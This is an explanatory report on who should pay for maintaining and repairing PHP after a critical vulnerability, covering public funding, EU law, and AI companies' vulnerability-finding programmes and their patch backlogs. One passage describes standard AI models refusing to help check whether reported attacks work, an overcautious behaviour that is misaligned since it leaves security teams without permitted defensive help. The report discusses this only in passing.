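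The main attraction for maintainers is that the money would recur. Joost de Valk, the founder of Yoast, which makes a widely used WordPress plugin, wants governments to make upstream funding a permanent part of procurement instead of giving occasional grants. Governments have to weigh a grant against schools and hospitals in every budget, whereas a maintenance line in a contract lasts as long as the contract. The funding also grows with use, because an authority that orders more PHP websites automatically pays more.

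Public bodies have also shown that they can pool money for shared code. More than 58 councils in Britain and Ireland jointly develop a version of Drupal and, Bergmann reports, save 50–80% compared with building their own sites. Cheaper websites gave them an easy reason to join, but paying for PHP itself would bring no such visible saving.

Preferring open source does not by itself produce money for maintainers. Since July 2024, German law has told federal authorities to prefer open-source software in new purchases. *Viel Public Money wenig Public Code* (2025), a talk at the German open-source conference FrOSCon, complained that authorities ignore such instructions and that purchasing offices have no experience with open source. It is also legally unsettled whether an authority may limit a tender to open source at all, a question that *Vergabeverfahren zur Bereitstellung, Entwicklung und Änderung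 von Computersoftware* (2026), from the Bundestag's research service, examines. EU rules require award criteria to relate to what the authority is buying. Maintenance of a product's components should meet that test more easily than a general donation would.

The European Commission has promised to reform public purchasing rules. According to the Open Source Initiative, the Commission's "Tech Sovereignty" package would make public bodies anchor customers for open source and remove barriers in tenders. These are still pledges, and PHP's maintainers would be no better off if public bodies bought from vendors that contribute nothing to the open-source projects they profit from.

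### Five steps for policymakers

On 3 November, Borek and Linksvayer asked governments to do five things:

1. Invest in shared security work, including maintenance, testing and repairs as well as audits.
2. Be responsible users, which means knowing what software they depend on, keeping it updated and checking that suppliers can do the same.
3. Take part upstream by contributing money, engineers, tests and fixes in ways that reduce maintainers' work.
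4. Give legal duties to the companies and operators that control how software is built into products and run, instead of to volunteers.
5. Raise the general standard of security through research, training, tools and safer programming languages.

Borek and Linksvayer give no sums and don't say which government should go first, so a minister could easily agree with all five steps and change little. The first step is the most useful for PHP because it covers the repairs that the grant for the 2024 audit left out. The third would need the same care as loans of company staff, and Borek and Linksvayer themselves warn against creating extra demands.

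The fifth step could one day prevent flaws like PHP2Shell, since safer languages rule out many memory errors, but rewriting PHP's engine in one would be a huge job.

Linksvayer works for GitHub and Borek for IBM, and both companies sell products that contain open-source code. Their fourth step would place duties on companies like their own, which makes it more credible. But the duty would be to secure products, and the post only encourages companies to pay the people who wrote the components.

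### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU has already put the fourth step into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU if it can connect to a device or network. Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, the companies that put these products on the market. The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Volunteers who contribute code to projects they don't control have no duties under the Act.

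| | Manufacturers | Open-source software stewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties, from 11 December 2027 | Assess risks, design products securely, list components, and provide security fixes, normally for at least five years | Keep a written security policy, encourage good handling of vulnerabilities, cooperate with authorities |
| Reporting flaws that attackers are using | Since 11 September 2026 | Only so far as they take part in development, under an article that takes effect in December 2027 |
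| Maximum fine for the most serious breaches | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Duty to pay maintainers | None | None |

When PHP released its emergency fixes, only the reporting duty applied, and it had begun 40 days earlier. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For example, a maker of storage devices that include PHP would have had to report attacks that used PHP2Shell against those devices.

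The Act does not cover most PHP users, because a bank or newspaper that runs its own website is not selling a product. It therefore can't make the thousands of companies that free ride on PHP contribute. Other EU rules do, however, require many important organisations to manage their security risks.

The Act's most practical provisions for maintainers concern components. From December 2027, a manufacturer must take care when it builds open-source code into a product, report any flaw it finds in that code to the maintainers, and share any fix it writes with them. PHP could then receive more reports, some with patches. Manufacturers with AI tools will probably find many flaws while checking their components, but the Act doesn't require them to write a fix that PHP can use.

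A manufacturer could meet its duty of care by hiring a maintainer or buying a support contract. It could also send the project a long security questionnaire, which costs almost nothing. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at OpenSSF, says the work falls on commercial companies, "not the upstream open source maintainers". He is right about the law, but companies can still ask, and a volunteer who wants to be helpful may spend an evening answering. Projects could refuse such requests or charge for them. The Act also lets the Commission create voluntary programmes for attesting that open-source software is secure, and if manufacturers pay for those attestations, maintainers could be paid for some of the paperwork.

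It is uncertain whether the PHP Foundation counts as a steward. It pays people to develop PHP over many years, which fits the definition, but it doesn't run the project, and another nonprofit holds its money and signs its contracts. If it does count, the extra work should be modest because PHP already has a written policy on vulnerabilities, and the Foundation could not be fined. But its security staff would have to spend some hours reporting to authorities during an emergency, when they have the least time.

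### American policy

On 26 October the US cyber security agency, CISA, added both PHP2Shell flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Federal agencies had until that Thursday to deal with them, according to a headline that Knebel links to. Ordering agencies to act gets fixes installed quickly, but it gives no support to the people who write them.

The US government does pay for some shared services, including the CVE system. In April 2025, CISA extended the contract for running that system less than a day before it would have expired. OpenSSF has advised American officials on open-source security since at least 2023, when its first priority was getting users to adopt repaired components faster. More recently it asked NIST, the US standards agency, for vulnerability information that different tools can share, which would mean fewer questions for maintainers from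 users who can't tell whether a flaw affects them.

### Can maintainers rely on public money?

#### Slow grants

Governments take time to spend money because they have to show that they chose fairly. PHP had 71 days between the first reports of a working attack and the release, and an ordinary tender could easily use up most of that. Public money is therefore poorly suited to emergencies unless the funder has signed the contracts beforehand. The Sovereign Tech Agency has begun to do this through a fellowship for maintainers and a resilience programme that uses contractors who already know some of the projects. A maintainer with a two-year fellowship can start on an urgent report the same day.

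#### National priorities

Governments fund software for their own reasons, which may not match PHP's needs. In a 2026 policy text, the Council of the EU refers to a full European technology stack and less reliance on a few foreign suppliers, though it adds that this does not mean isolation or protectionism. PHP benefits from such aims for now, because Europe's alternatives to American office software include PHP applications. But the same aims might lead governments to favour a new European product over 30-year-old code used worldwide.

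National control can disrupt security work. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source*, a US export-control order barred foreigners, including allies, from two AI models known for finding vulnerabilities, and the company responsible switched the feature off for everyone within hours. PHP's paid developers live in eight countries, and its security team uses a restricted AI tool from OpenAI to check reports. A similar order could take that tool away during an emergency. Funding from several governments would reduce the danger of depending on one, as long as they don't demand control of the work.

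#### Political cuts

Public budgets can change when governments do. In late 2024, German politicians planned to raise the fund's 2025 budget to about €19 million, around €2 million more than Reinvantage's figure for that year. The centre for digital sovereignty, ZenDiS, develops the German government's open-source office software. Its future was uncertain in November 2026, according to *Der Stack wird Pflicht, bevor er fertig ist* (Knebel, 2026), even though the coalition agreement promised the federal administration such software by October 2028.

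Companies are no more dependable than governments. Tech Monitor warns that projects relying on private contributions are vulnerable when a company changes strategy, and sponsorship of PHP fell between its first year and 2023. Having both kinds of funder is safer, because a recession or an election rarely makes all of them leave at once. A project that gets half its income from one ministry still relies too heavily on a single funder, just as it would if the money came from a company like JetBrains.

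#### Audits without repairs

PHP's experience after the 2024 audit gives this objection more support than it gives the other three. An audit appeals to funders because it has a fixed price and produces a report that a minister can show to parliament, but nobody knows what the repairs will cost until the audit is finished.

A funder could handle this uncertainty by setting aside a repair budget when it orders the audit and releasing the money as maintainers confirm faults. If they confirm few, the rest could pay for tests or for a second audit a year later, when better AI tools are available. The contract should also name someone to follow up on unfinished work, because the first signs of PHP2Shell appeared during a repair, not in the auditors' report.

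## The case that AI companies and bug finders should help with repairs

Many of the people who send security reports to maintainers do not work for an organization that has budgeted for repairs. One proposal is that these finders, and the companies whose AI models made the flaws easy to find, should help fix them. A security firm that discovers a famous flaw gains publicity and customers, and the company that made the model gets advertising for it, while the maintainers mostly get more work.

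Sharing the cost could also improve the reports. In Contrast Security's example, reading the findings would have cost far more than the scan. A company that can leave the reading to volunteers has little reason to weed out bad findings. If it had to check each finding or write the fix, it would probably send fewer and better ones.

The case for helping with repairs applies to AI companies even when outside users send the reports, because those users pay for the models. But nobody can reliably tell which model helped with a report, so charging AI companies per report wouldn't work. Paying into a shared fund is more practical, and several AI companies already do.

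### FFmpeg and Google

This argument became a public quarrel in autumn 2025. Volunteers write nearly all of FFmpeg, a set of tools for playing and converting audio and video that Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use. Google's AI tool Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from the 1995 game Rebel Assault II. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* explains that the flaw affected only the first 10 to 20 frames. FFmpeg's developers fixed it and complained about "CVE slop".

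FFmpeg's developers had been under strain since the summer. In August, Niedermayer (2025), one of the developers, told the project's mailing list that 17 vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz were still open. OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed data. Niedermayer gave the constant stream of security issues as one reason version 8.0 was late.

Google's Project Zero researchers also set deadlines, giving developers 90 days before they publish the details of a flaw. In July 2025, Google announced a trial, which included Big Sleep, of telling the public within about a week of reporting a flaw that it had done so (Willis 2025). These early notices give only the project, the product and the dates, although TechSpot described them as disclosing the vulnerability itself.

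FFmpeg's developers wanted Google to send patches, and asked whether it was "really fair that trillion-dollar corporations run AI" on people's hobby code and then expect volunteers to fix it. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected the arguments on both sides. FFmpeg's supporters said that public deadlines drive skilled volunteers away, and FFmpeg said it had lost one of its most brilliant engineers this way. Google's defenders replied that Google had not created the flaw, that such widely used software has to be secure whoever writes it, and that attackers with similar tools would soon have found it. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc argued that publishing vulnerability information serves the public.

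The age of the game matters less than FFmpeg implied. An attacker can choose what kind of video file to send, so an obscure decoder can be dangerous in any program that leaves it switched on. FFmpeg had a stronger argument about who should write the fix. Google relies on FFmpeg in its own products, so it had a reason to send a fix even if bug finders in general have no duty to. Willis justified the early notice mainly by pointing to chips and their drivers, whose makers have paid staff. He accepted that the notice might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to a few vendors, but made no separate rule for volunteers.

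Google had also paid for maintenance before. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a library for reading structured data files, once lived partly on Google's bug bounties. He stepped back when that income shrank, and a donation from Google let him return in January 2022, LWN reported. By 2025 he was unpaid again and spending hours on security reports from other people, and he stopped maintaining the library.

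Google has moved towards what FFmpeg asked for. On 6 October 2025, before the quarrel peaked, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had begun sending open-source projects patches that its AI agent, CodeMender, had written and people had reviewed. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached CodeMender's patches to some of its reports on C and C++ programs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google's engineers check each patch during the trial phase, that projects can opt out, and that Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code.

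In April 2026 FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic for patches to a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. When a user asked why FFmpeg wasn't angry about AI-written submissions this time, it answered that the patches "appear to be written by humans", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). So FFmpeg objected more to unfinished work than to AI.

### What the companies have given

AI companies and security firms describe their support in large round numbers that combine cash with credits for their own products. A project like PHP can use only the cash to pay developers.

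| Programme | Money | Model access | Staff time | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI) | None listed for maintainers | ChatGPT Pro for six months, API credits | An engineer for a week | 679 written, 472 accepted |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | $4 million | Up to $100 million in credits, mostly not reserved for open source | Outside firms check reports | Some, including FFmpeg's |
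| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | None | $35 million in credits | None listed | One purpose of the grants |
| Alpha-Omega | Over $7 million a year | Arranged scans with Mythos | Grants pay for engineers | Nearly 100 public fixes in a month across PHP projects |
| Athena (Chainguard) | None listed | Members use their own | Chainguard builds fixes | About 2,000 at launch |

#### Patch the Planet and Daybreak

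OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced the programme on 22 June, with the security firm Trail of Bits as the main partner and Calif and HackerOne assisting. Engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand, and offer patches and tests. The maintainers decide what to accept.

Some of the help goes beyond fixing flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, its engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37. For python.org, the Python language's website, the engineers added an automatic check for weaknesses in the scripts that build and test the site's code, and fixed everything it flagged. For other projects, they wrote tests and features that the maintainers had been meaning to add.

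PHP also got access to Daybreak Red, the OpenAI tier that PHP's security team uses to check reports. Ordinary models often refuse to work on attacks, even when the user needs to check whether a reported attack works. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, its standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% and the specialised model available through Daybreak Red completed 95%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions for access, which include identity checks, monitoring and limits on use.

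OpenAI's largest pledge is the $1 billion it promised in September for subsidised access, training and technical support over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists open-source maintainers alongside water companies, electricity grids, local governments and small banks, with support starting in the United States. It sets no share for maintainers, so the total gives little indication of how much PHP might receive.

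#### Glasswing and the Mythos scans

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, according to its *Project Glasswing*. The credits also cover launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that $2.5 million of the donations went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. The $4 million is about five times what the PHP Foundation spent in 2025.

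In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund pays in Claude credits and will begin with a few large grants, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the price. They are still worth having if a project would otherwise have bought Claude, but few volunteer projects would have.

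Even some of the cash pays for finding flaws. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that Apache used Anthropic's donation for a programme that scans its projects. The programme began after Alpha-Omega's contacts scanned two Apache projects with Mythos and produced unusually detailed results.

Getting a Mythos scan often depended on personal contacts. Daubois credits PHP's access mostly to connections made at Alpha-Omega. Symfony, a widely used PHP framework, had worked with Anthropic on another project, asked its contacts there, and got a one-off scan that found 19 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that he signed a contract to get access for curl and waited for weeks, until Alpha-Omega offered to have somebody else run the scan for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted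 one.

#### Alpha-Omega's cash

AI companies' money reaches maintainers mainly through Alpha-Omega, whose backers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon Web Services and the bank Citi. In March 2026, all of them except Citi together gave $12.5 million in grants for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage (Linux Foundation, 2026). That is enough to pay 125 engineers $100,000 each for a year. The grant for Volker Dusch's post at the PHP Foundation followed in May and apparently came from this money. The PHP Foundation did not publish the amount.

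The first month's results were good value for one salary. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that Dusch and his helpers scanned over 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and spoke to 35 maintainers. They passed on hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, and nearly a hundred public fixes followed. Dusch counted a fix shared by about 200 repositories only once. He had little time left for the PHP engine itself, where AI tools gave worse results and the reports were harder to understand.

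#### Athena

Chainguard, the company that published PHP's fix early, announced the Athena coalition in June 2026. Its members, including Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and several banks, send in flaws they have found with AI. Chainguard removes duplicates and builds repaired versions of the affected software, which members can use privately for 30 days before the flaws become public, according to Chainguard's *Athena*. Chainguard then passes the fixes to the original projects through Akrites, a response team that the Linux Foundation set up with AI companies, banks and security firms.

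Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reported Lorenc's statement at the launch that Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Those patches could save maintainers a lot of work. But Chainguard also sells the repaired versions, and its product is worth more while everyone else is waiting for the fixes. Members have a fair claim to some benefit for the work they pay for. After October, though, PHP's maintainers might hesitate to trust an arrangement that depends on Chainguard keeping to an agreed date.

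### Reports still outnumber repairs

Most of the issues that Patch the Planet had reported by early November had no patch, although the programme offers "Patches, not just findings". The programme's own figures, from Trail of Bits, list 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Of these, 1,376 had no patch and 679 (33%) had one. Projects had accepted patches for 472 (23%).

Anthropic's numbers are lower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the company's count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published a newer one on 2 November.

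| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and, as far as it knew, maintainers fixed about three a day. At that rate, the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real situation is somewhat better, because projects don't always tell Anthropic about a fix and some had received their reports only recently. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

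Patch the Planet's higher share of accepted fixes suggests that sending engineers helps, but the two programmes also differ in other ways. For example, Patch the Planet's projects had applied to join and agreed to work with the engineers, while many of Anthropic's 680 projects may not have expected a report.

Money alone could pay for many of these repairs. If each of the 4,458 took eight hours, at the $72 an hour implied by Contrast's example, they would cost about $2.6 million in total. That is less than Anthropic has donated and a small fraction of its credits. But eight hours is a guess, and some repairs, like PHP's, take months. People who know the code well enough are also hard to hire.

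### Who repaired PHP

PHP got more from these programmes than most projects did. Patch the Planet brought in Calif. The PHP Foundation had already scanned PHP with Mythos, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the danger clear. Their proof ended months of indecision inside the security team, which donations had not done.

The Foundation's donors paid for most of the repair. If its three full-time developers spent all ten weeks on it at $100,000 a year each, their labour cost about $58,000, which OpenAI could easily have afforded.

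A patch from OpenAI or Calif would not necessarily have sped up the release much. The team already had several patches to choose from, and an outside one would have needed review by the same few experts. The outside firms helped more by sending more attacks to test the fix against and by contacting cloud hosts.

AI companies did pay for part of the response through Alpha-Omega's grant for Dusch. But that grant is temporary, and people will have to repair the engine for as long as anyone uses PHP.

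### What a finder can do besides reporting

The easiest way for bug finders to help is to write reports that maintainers can check quickly. Daubois asks for a short script that triggers the fault, along with the PHP version, the operating system, the build settings and any sanitizer output. Dusch found that maintainers wanted to judge the findings themselves, so he concentrated on making reproducers for them.

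Finders should also read a project's documents before deciding how serious a flaw is. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance. Its engineers got far fewer false positives for pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, because the project has written down what it does and doesn't count as a security problem.

A patch helps most when the finder first asks whether the maintainers want one. When Trail of Bits reported eight problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, the maintainers wrote and merged all the fixes themselves within hours. They knew the code and evidently had the time. Other maintainers would rather receive a patch with tests, because they can adjust the patch as needed.

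Bug finders can also control how quickly they report bugs. In its May update, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a report on longform.social. A company with thousands of findings could send each project only as many as its maintainers can fix, starting with the most dangerous.

Deadlines should be flexible too, but PHP's experience is a reason to keep them. In 2024 no outsider had reported the memory problem, so the team had no deadline. After outsiders reported an attack, the team finished the repair well within Google's 90-day limit. A finder could set a date and extend it while the maintainers are making progress, which would put less pressure on volunteers without letting a difficult repair be forgotten.

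Finally, finders can test the repair. They already have a working attack and can look for variations that a proposed fix misses. PHP had this help and still released an incomplete fix, so it would be worth paying the finders to keep testing for a few weeks after the release.

### Objections

#### Attackers would find the flaws anyway

Maintainers are better off knowing about flaws. Bug finders say that keeping quiet would only leave the flaws for criminals to find, and OpenAI makes this argument for Daybreak. The PHP case supports it, since more than one team found the same flaw independently.

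But this is an argument for looking for vulnerabilities, and it doesn't settle who should pay to fix them. If attackers will soon find the same vulnerabilities, a report without a fix gives users little protection, and the finder has more reason to help. Publishing the details when a deadline expires could even put users at greater risk if the maintainers haven't had time to act.

#### Help that a company can withdraw

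A project that relies on a donated model may lose access to it. Patch the Planet's ChatGPT subscriptions last six months, and by October Daubois was writing about PHP's Mythos access in the past tense. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. A security team that lost such a tool would have to go back to sorting reports by hand, while at least as many reports kept arriving.

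Projects can reduce this risk by using several suppliers and controlling the surrounding tools themselves. Dusch and his counterparts in other language communities are building Scrutineer, a shared scanning tool that lets people with access to different models scan projects for each other. Cash is safer still, because a project can spend it on any available tool or on paying a person.

#### Publicity

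Stenberg called the excitement over Mythos "primarily marketing". He had a fair point about curl, where the scan found one minor vulnerability, but he also thanked Anthropic and Alpha-Omega for the scan and hoped for more. A donated scan can be useful even if the donor wants publicity.

Publicity affects what companies choose to give. Chainguard's website displays 21,175 "validated zero days", flaws that nobody had fixed when they were found, because a large number of discoveries is impressive. A large number of merged fixes would be better evidence of help. Trail of Bits deserves credit for publishing its unfinished work next to its successes, and other companies' partners could ask them to do the same.

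#### Discouraging honest reports

A bug finder's obligation to help with repairs has to depend on their means. Few people can write a safe repair for PHP's engine, so if every finder had to supply a patch, a student who noticed a flaw there might say nothing, or post it on social media. A student should send a clear report, while a company that scans hundreds of projects should also budget for repairs before it starts. A model maker could do this by giving maintainers some cash for each dollar of scanning credits it provides. At even ten cents per dollar, Anthropic's $35 million fund would come with $3.5 million for maintainers, enough to pay for four organisations the size of the PHP Foundation for a year.

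## The case for changing how projects and users work

For months, PHP's security team could not agree on a fix, and many servers run versions of PHP that no longer get official fixes. More money from companies, governments or AI firms would not by itself have changed either. Some people therefore put more weight on how projects make decisions, how much work maintainers agree to take on, and how well users maintain their servers. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* comes close to this view. It describes the PHP Foundation's shortage of people, then blames a deeper problem on "the internet's lazy development practices and systems administration".

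### Faster decisions at PHP

#### Majority votes

The PHP Foundation said on 21 October that the security team was changing its processes so that it can decide by majority. Under the old consensus rule, one serious objection could hold up a repair. Suppose a team has seven members, and each has a one-in-five chance of objecting strongly to any given repair, independently of the others. All seven will accept a repair only 21% of the time (0.8^7), but at least four will accept it 97% of the time. Even with three repairs to choose from, a team that needs consensus has only about an even chance of finding one that nobody strongly objects to. In practice, members tend to worry about the same drawbacks, so the gap between the two rules is smaller.

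Voting may also reduce the fear of making the wrong choice, because the whole team shares the blame if a repair breaks websites.

With three or more options, though, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the members rank the repairs A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever repair the team picks, most members would rather have a different one. The team can avoid this by agreeing in advance how to count the votes. It should also put "leave it unfixed for now" on the ballot, so that doing nothing needs a majority too.

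A vote might not have produced a fix in 2024. Nobody knew of a working attack, so a majority might well have chosen to wait.

#### The Ecosystem Security Team

The PHP Foundation created this team in May 2026 to triage reports, build tools, support projects with few maintainers and find solutions for projects with none. The team can relieve the shortage of engine experts by taking over their other work. Its lead, Volker Dusch, also connects the security team with the Foundation's leadership, which had apparently heard about the memory problem late.

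The extra capacity for the engine was small at first. Alexandre Daubois, who joined in July to help the security team, spends "a few hours a week" on its reports, according to the PHP Foundation (2026). If each report takes four hours, he can handle about one a week, out of the eight that PHP closes or turns into a CVE.

The dates also suggest that the new team did not restart the repair by itself. The team had existed for twelve weeks when Calif and OpenAI reported the memory problem on 11 August. Dusch had spent the team's first month mostly on other PHP projects, according to the PHP Foundation. The team's work probably mattered more after August, when many people had to coordinate a release.

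#### Earlier escalation

Greig reports dozens of changes, including a promise to tell the Foundation's leaders sooner about serious flaws whose fixes are stuck. The leaders still could not order the security team to choose a fix, because the Foundation doesn't run the project. But they could pay someone to test the competing fixes or look for an attack, and they could ask for an update every few weeks.

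The promise to send only serious cases to the leadership might have missed the memory problem, because in 2024 nobody had shown that it was a serious vulnerability. A time limit would work better. For example, any suspected memory fault still open after 60 days could go to a named person, however unlikely an attack seems.

That person would need a complete list of known problems. In April 2025, The PHP Foundation announced that developers had addressed all the issues identified in the previous year's audit. This may have been true of the auditors' own findings, but a problem that a developer had noticed while fixing one of them was still open. Anyone who tracked only the audit's list would have thought the work was finished.

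### What maintainers may refuse

The second part of the argument is that maintainers should do less of what strangers ask. In its August guide for people who run PHP libraries and applications, the PHP Foundation says they decide which faults count, how fast to work and whether to accept a report. It suggests a short first reply saying that the maintainer works on the project in their spare time. The maintainer can add that a first assessment may take up to two weeks, but only if they can meet that deadline.

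A maintainer may also answer that the software works as designed. This is reasonable when an attack requires permissions that the project gives only to trusted people, such as a site's administrators. If the finder disagrees, the Ecosystem Security Team can give a second opinion. Maintainers who receive many careless AI-written reports can also forward them to the team.

In return, the guide asks maintainers to acknowledge a report within a few days, because finders who hear nothing may get frustrated and publish. Maintainers also lose control of the timeline if the details leak, and the Foundation then advises them to publish the fix as soon as possible, even if things are untidy. PHP could not quite follow this advice in October, when it waited most of a day for its packagers.

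The two-year delay counts against letting maintainers set their own pace, because PHP's security team did so and users remained exposed to a flaw that nobody had told them about. But a deadline doesn't protect users if nobody has time to meet it, and a maintainer who gives up won't fix anything. A fair compromise would be to let maintainers refuse work as long as they say publicly what they won't do. If they state on a library's page that nobody has time to handle security reports, a company can pay someone to do it or choose another library.

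#### PHP's rules for reports

PHP's classification policy puts several kinds of report outside the definition of a vulnerability. Daubois lists some that the policy excludes:

- harmful code that is valid PHP
- FFI, a feature that lets PHP programs call C code directly
- ways around `open_basedir`, a setting that limits which folders a script can open

In most of these cases the attacker can already run PHP code on the server, so the fault gives them little they didn't have. Many of these faults are still bugs, and PHP accepts reports of them on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help.

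Daubois welcomes reports from people who used AI to find a fault or write it up, on the same conditions as any others. Before sending a report, they must reproduce the fault on a build of PHP, check it against the policy and understand what they are sending. He also asks people not to send long, dramatic reports about something simple. These conditions move some of the checking back to the finder, who chose to use the tool.

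None of these rules would have excluded Calif's report of the out-of-memory flaw, which came with a working attack.

#### Stricter filters

Other projects have gone further. Curl ended its bug bounty and later refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Nick Wellnhofer, who has since stopped maintaining libxml2, announced in June 2025 that he would no longer keep security reports secret and would treat them like any other bugs. According to the PHP Foundation's guide, many maintainers accept a report only once they have a failing test, because they need to be able to reproduce the problem.

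A strict filter may reject a real flaw. Judging by PHP's figures since July, roughly 12 of every 100 reports lead to a CVE. Suppose a new rule rejects 70 of the other 88, along with one of the 12 real ones. At three hours each, rejecting the 70 saves 210 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, but the team misses one flaw. That is usually a good trade, because most flaws are minor and the team can spend the time repairing the other eleven, but it is a terrible one if the missed flaw is as serious as PHP2Shell. The team may also never learn how many real flaws its rule rejects, since nobody reads the rejected reports closely.

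The result depends a lot on what counts as proof. A rule that required a working attack would have excluded the 2024 finding, when an attack was still theoretical. A rule that required only a script that corrupts memory might have accepted it, if anyone could trigger the fault on demand. The second rule is better for a project like PHP, where skilled people may need weeks to turn memory corruption into an attack.

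AI tools have also made it easier for honest finders to meet such a rule, because a model can write the script for them. A project could run each script automatically on an isolated machine, then ask a person to read only the reports whose scripts trigger a fault. This would filter out invented crashes with little human effort, but not the duplicates and harmless bugs that take up much of the time spent on reports at curl and the Linux kernel.

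PHP has a partial safeguard for reports that its policy excludes, because Daniel Scherzer works on those that still describe bugs. Barron points out that fixing these bugs also prevents future reports about them. The project could add a second safeguard by keeping a list of unproven memory faults and retesting them whenever a much better AI model comes out.

### Servers that never get the fix

A fix protects only the servers that install it, however quickly PHP's developers work. The October flaws affect every version since PHP 5.4, which came out in 2012. The developers published fixed releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5 because they had stopped supporting the older ones.

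Security companies have tried to measure how many servers this leaves out. VirusTotal (2026), Google's service for checking suspicious files and websites, counted the internet addresses where it could identify PHP. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) used a scan from the day before the release. Cisco Talos' *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026) made an initial estimate from public sources.

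| Source | What it measured | Total | On versions without official fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Internet addresses running PHP | 5.1 million | At least 758,000, or 15% of the total |
| Modat | PHP services reachable from the internet | 4.4 million | About 79% of those with a known version |
| Cisco Talos | PHP systems | Not given | About 50% |

The percentages differ so much partly because the companies divide by different totals. VirusTotal divides the number of old versions it could identify by all the addresses, including any that hide their version, so its 15% is a minimum. Modat leaves out services with an unknown version. Careful administrators often hide the version number, so the servers that show it probably run older versions than average, and Modat's 79% is probably too high for PHP as a whole. Cisco Talos's estimate falls between the two, but the company doesn't explain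 its calculation.

None of these figures counts websites. One address at a hosting company can serve hundreds of small sites, while a large site may use many addresses. Greig also warns that VirusTotal's numbers show how widely PHP is visible on the internet, not how many systems are confirmed vulnerable.

A version number can also make a patched server look unsupported. Ubuntu 22.04 comes with PHP 8.1, and Ubuntu publishes its own security fixes for that release until 2027, so a scanner can flag a server whose owner has installed every fix. PHP's security team wrote minimal patches for three versions in the range "8.1 or older", so Cisco Talos overstated the problem when it wrote that no patch exists for any of them. People who run those three versions can apply the patches or get a repaired package from a supplier, but they have to know that they need one.

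Cisco Talos's 50% figure describes systems whose version gets no official fix, not the share of owners who will ignore an available update. Owners of those systems can still protect themselves by upgrading, and some owners of supported versions will neglect to update.

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* helps to separate these groups. Censys scans the internet repeatedly and records when a service previously seen on an affected version first appears on a fixed one. For supported versions, the tracker also shows how many releases behind each service is. If a service is six releases behind, that suggests its owner doesn't install updates, but a service on PHP 7.4 may belong to someone who installed every update until that version stopped receiving them.

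#### Why owners fall behind

"Lazy" fairly describes some owners who don't upgrade, but not all. Moving from PHP 7.4 to 8.2 can break an old application, and a small shop may have lost touch with the developer who built its website. The owner would also have to pay for work that changes nothing customers can see. Those who do upgrade may soon have to do so again. On 21 October, Cisco Talos advised everyone on PHP 8.1 or older to move to 8.2 or later, but official fixes for 8.2 will end on 31 December, 71 days after that advice.

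PHP publishes these dates years ahead, so a company can budget for upgrades. The company also needs to know where it runs PHP and who is responsible for updating it, which many operators had to work out during the emergency. European law imposes similar duties on some companies, but not on most owners of ordinary websites.

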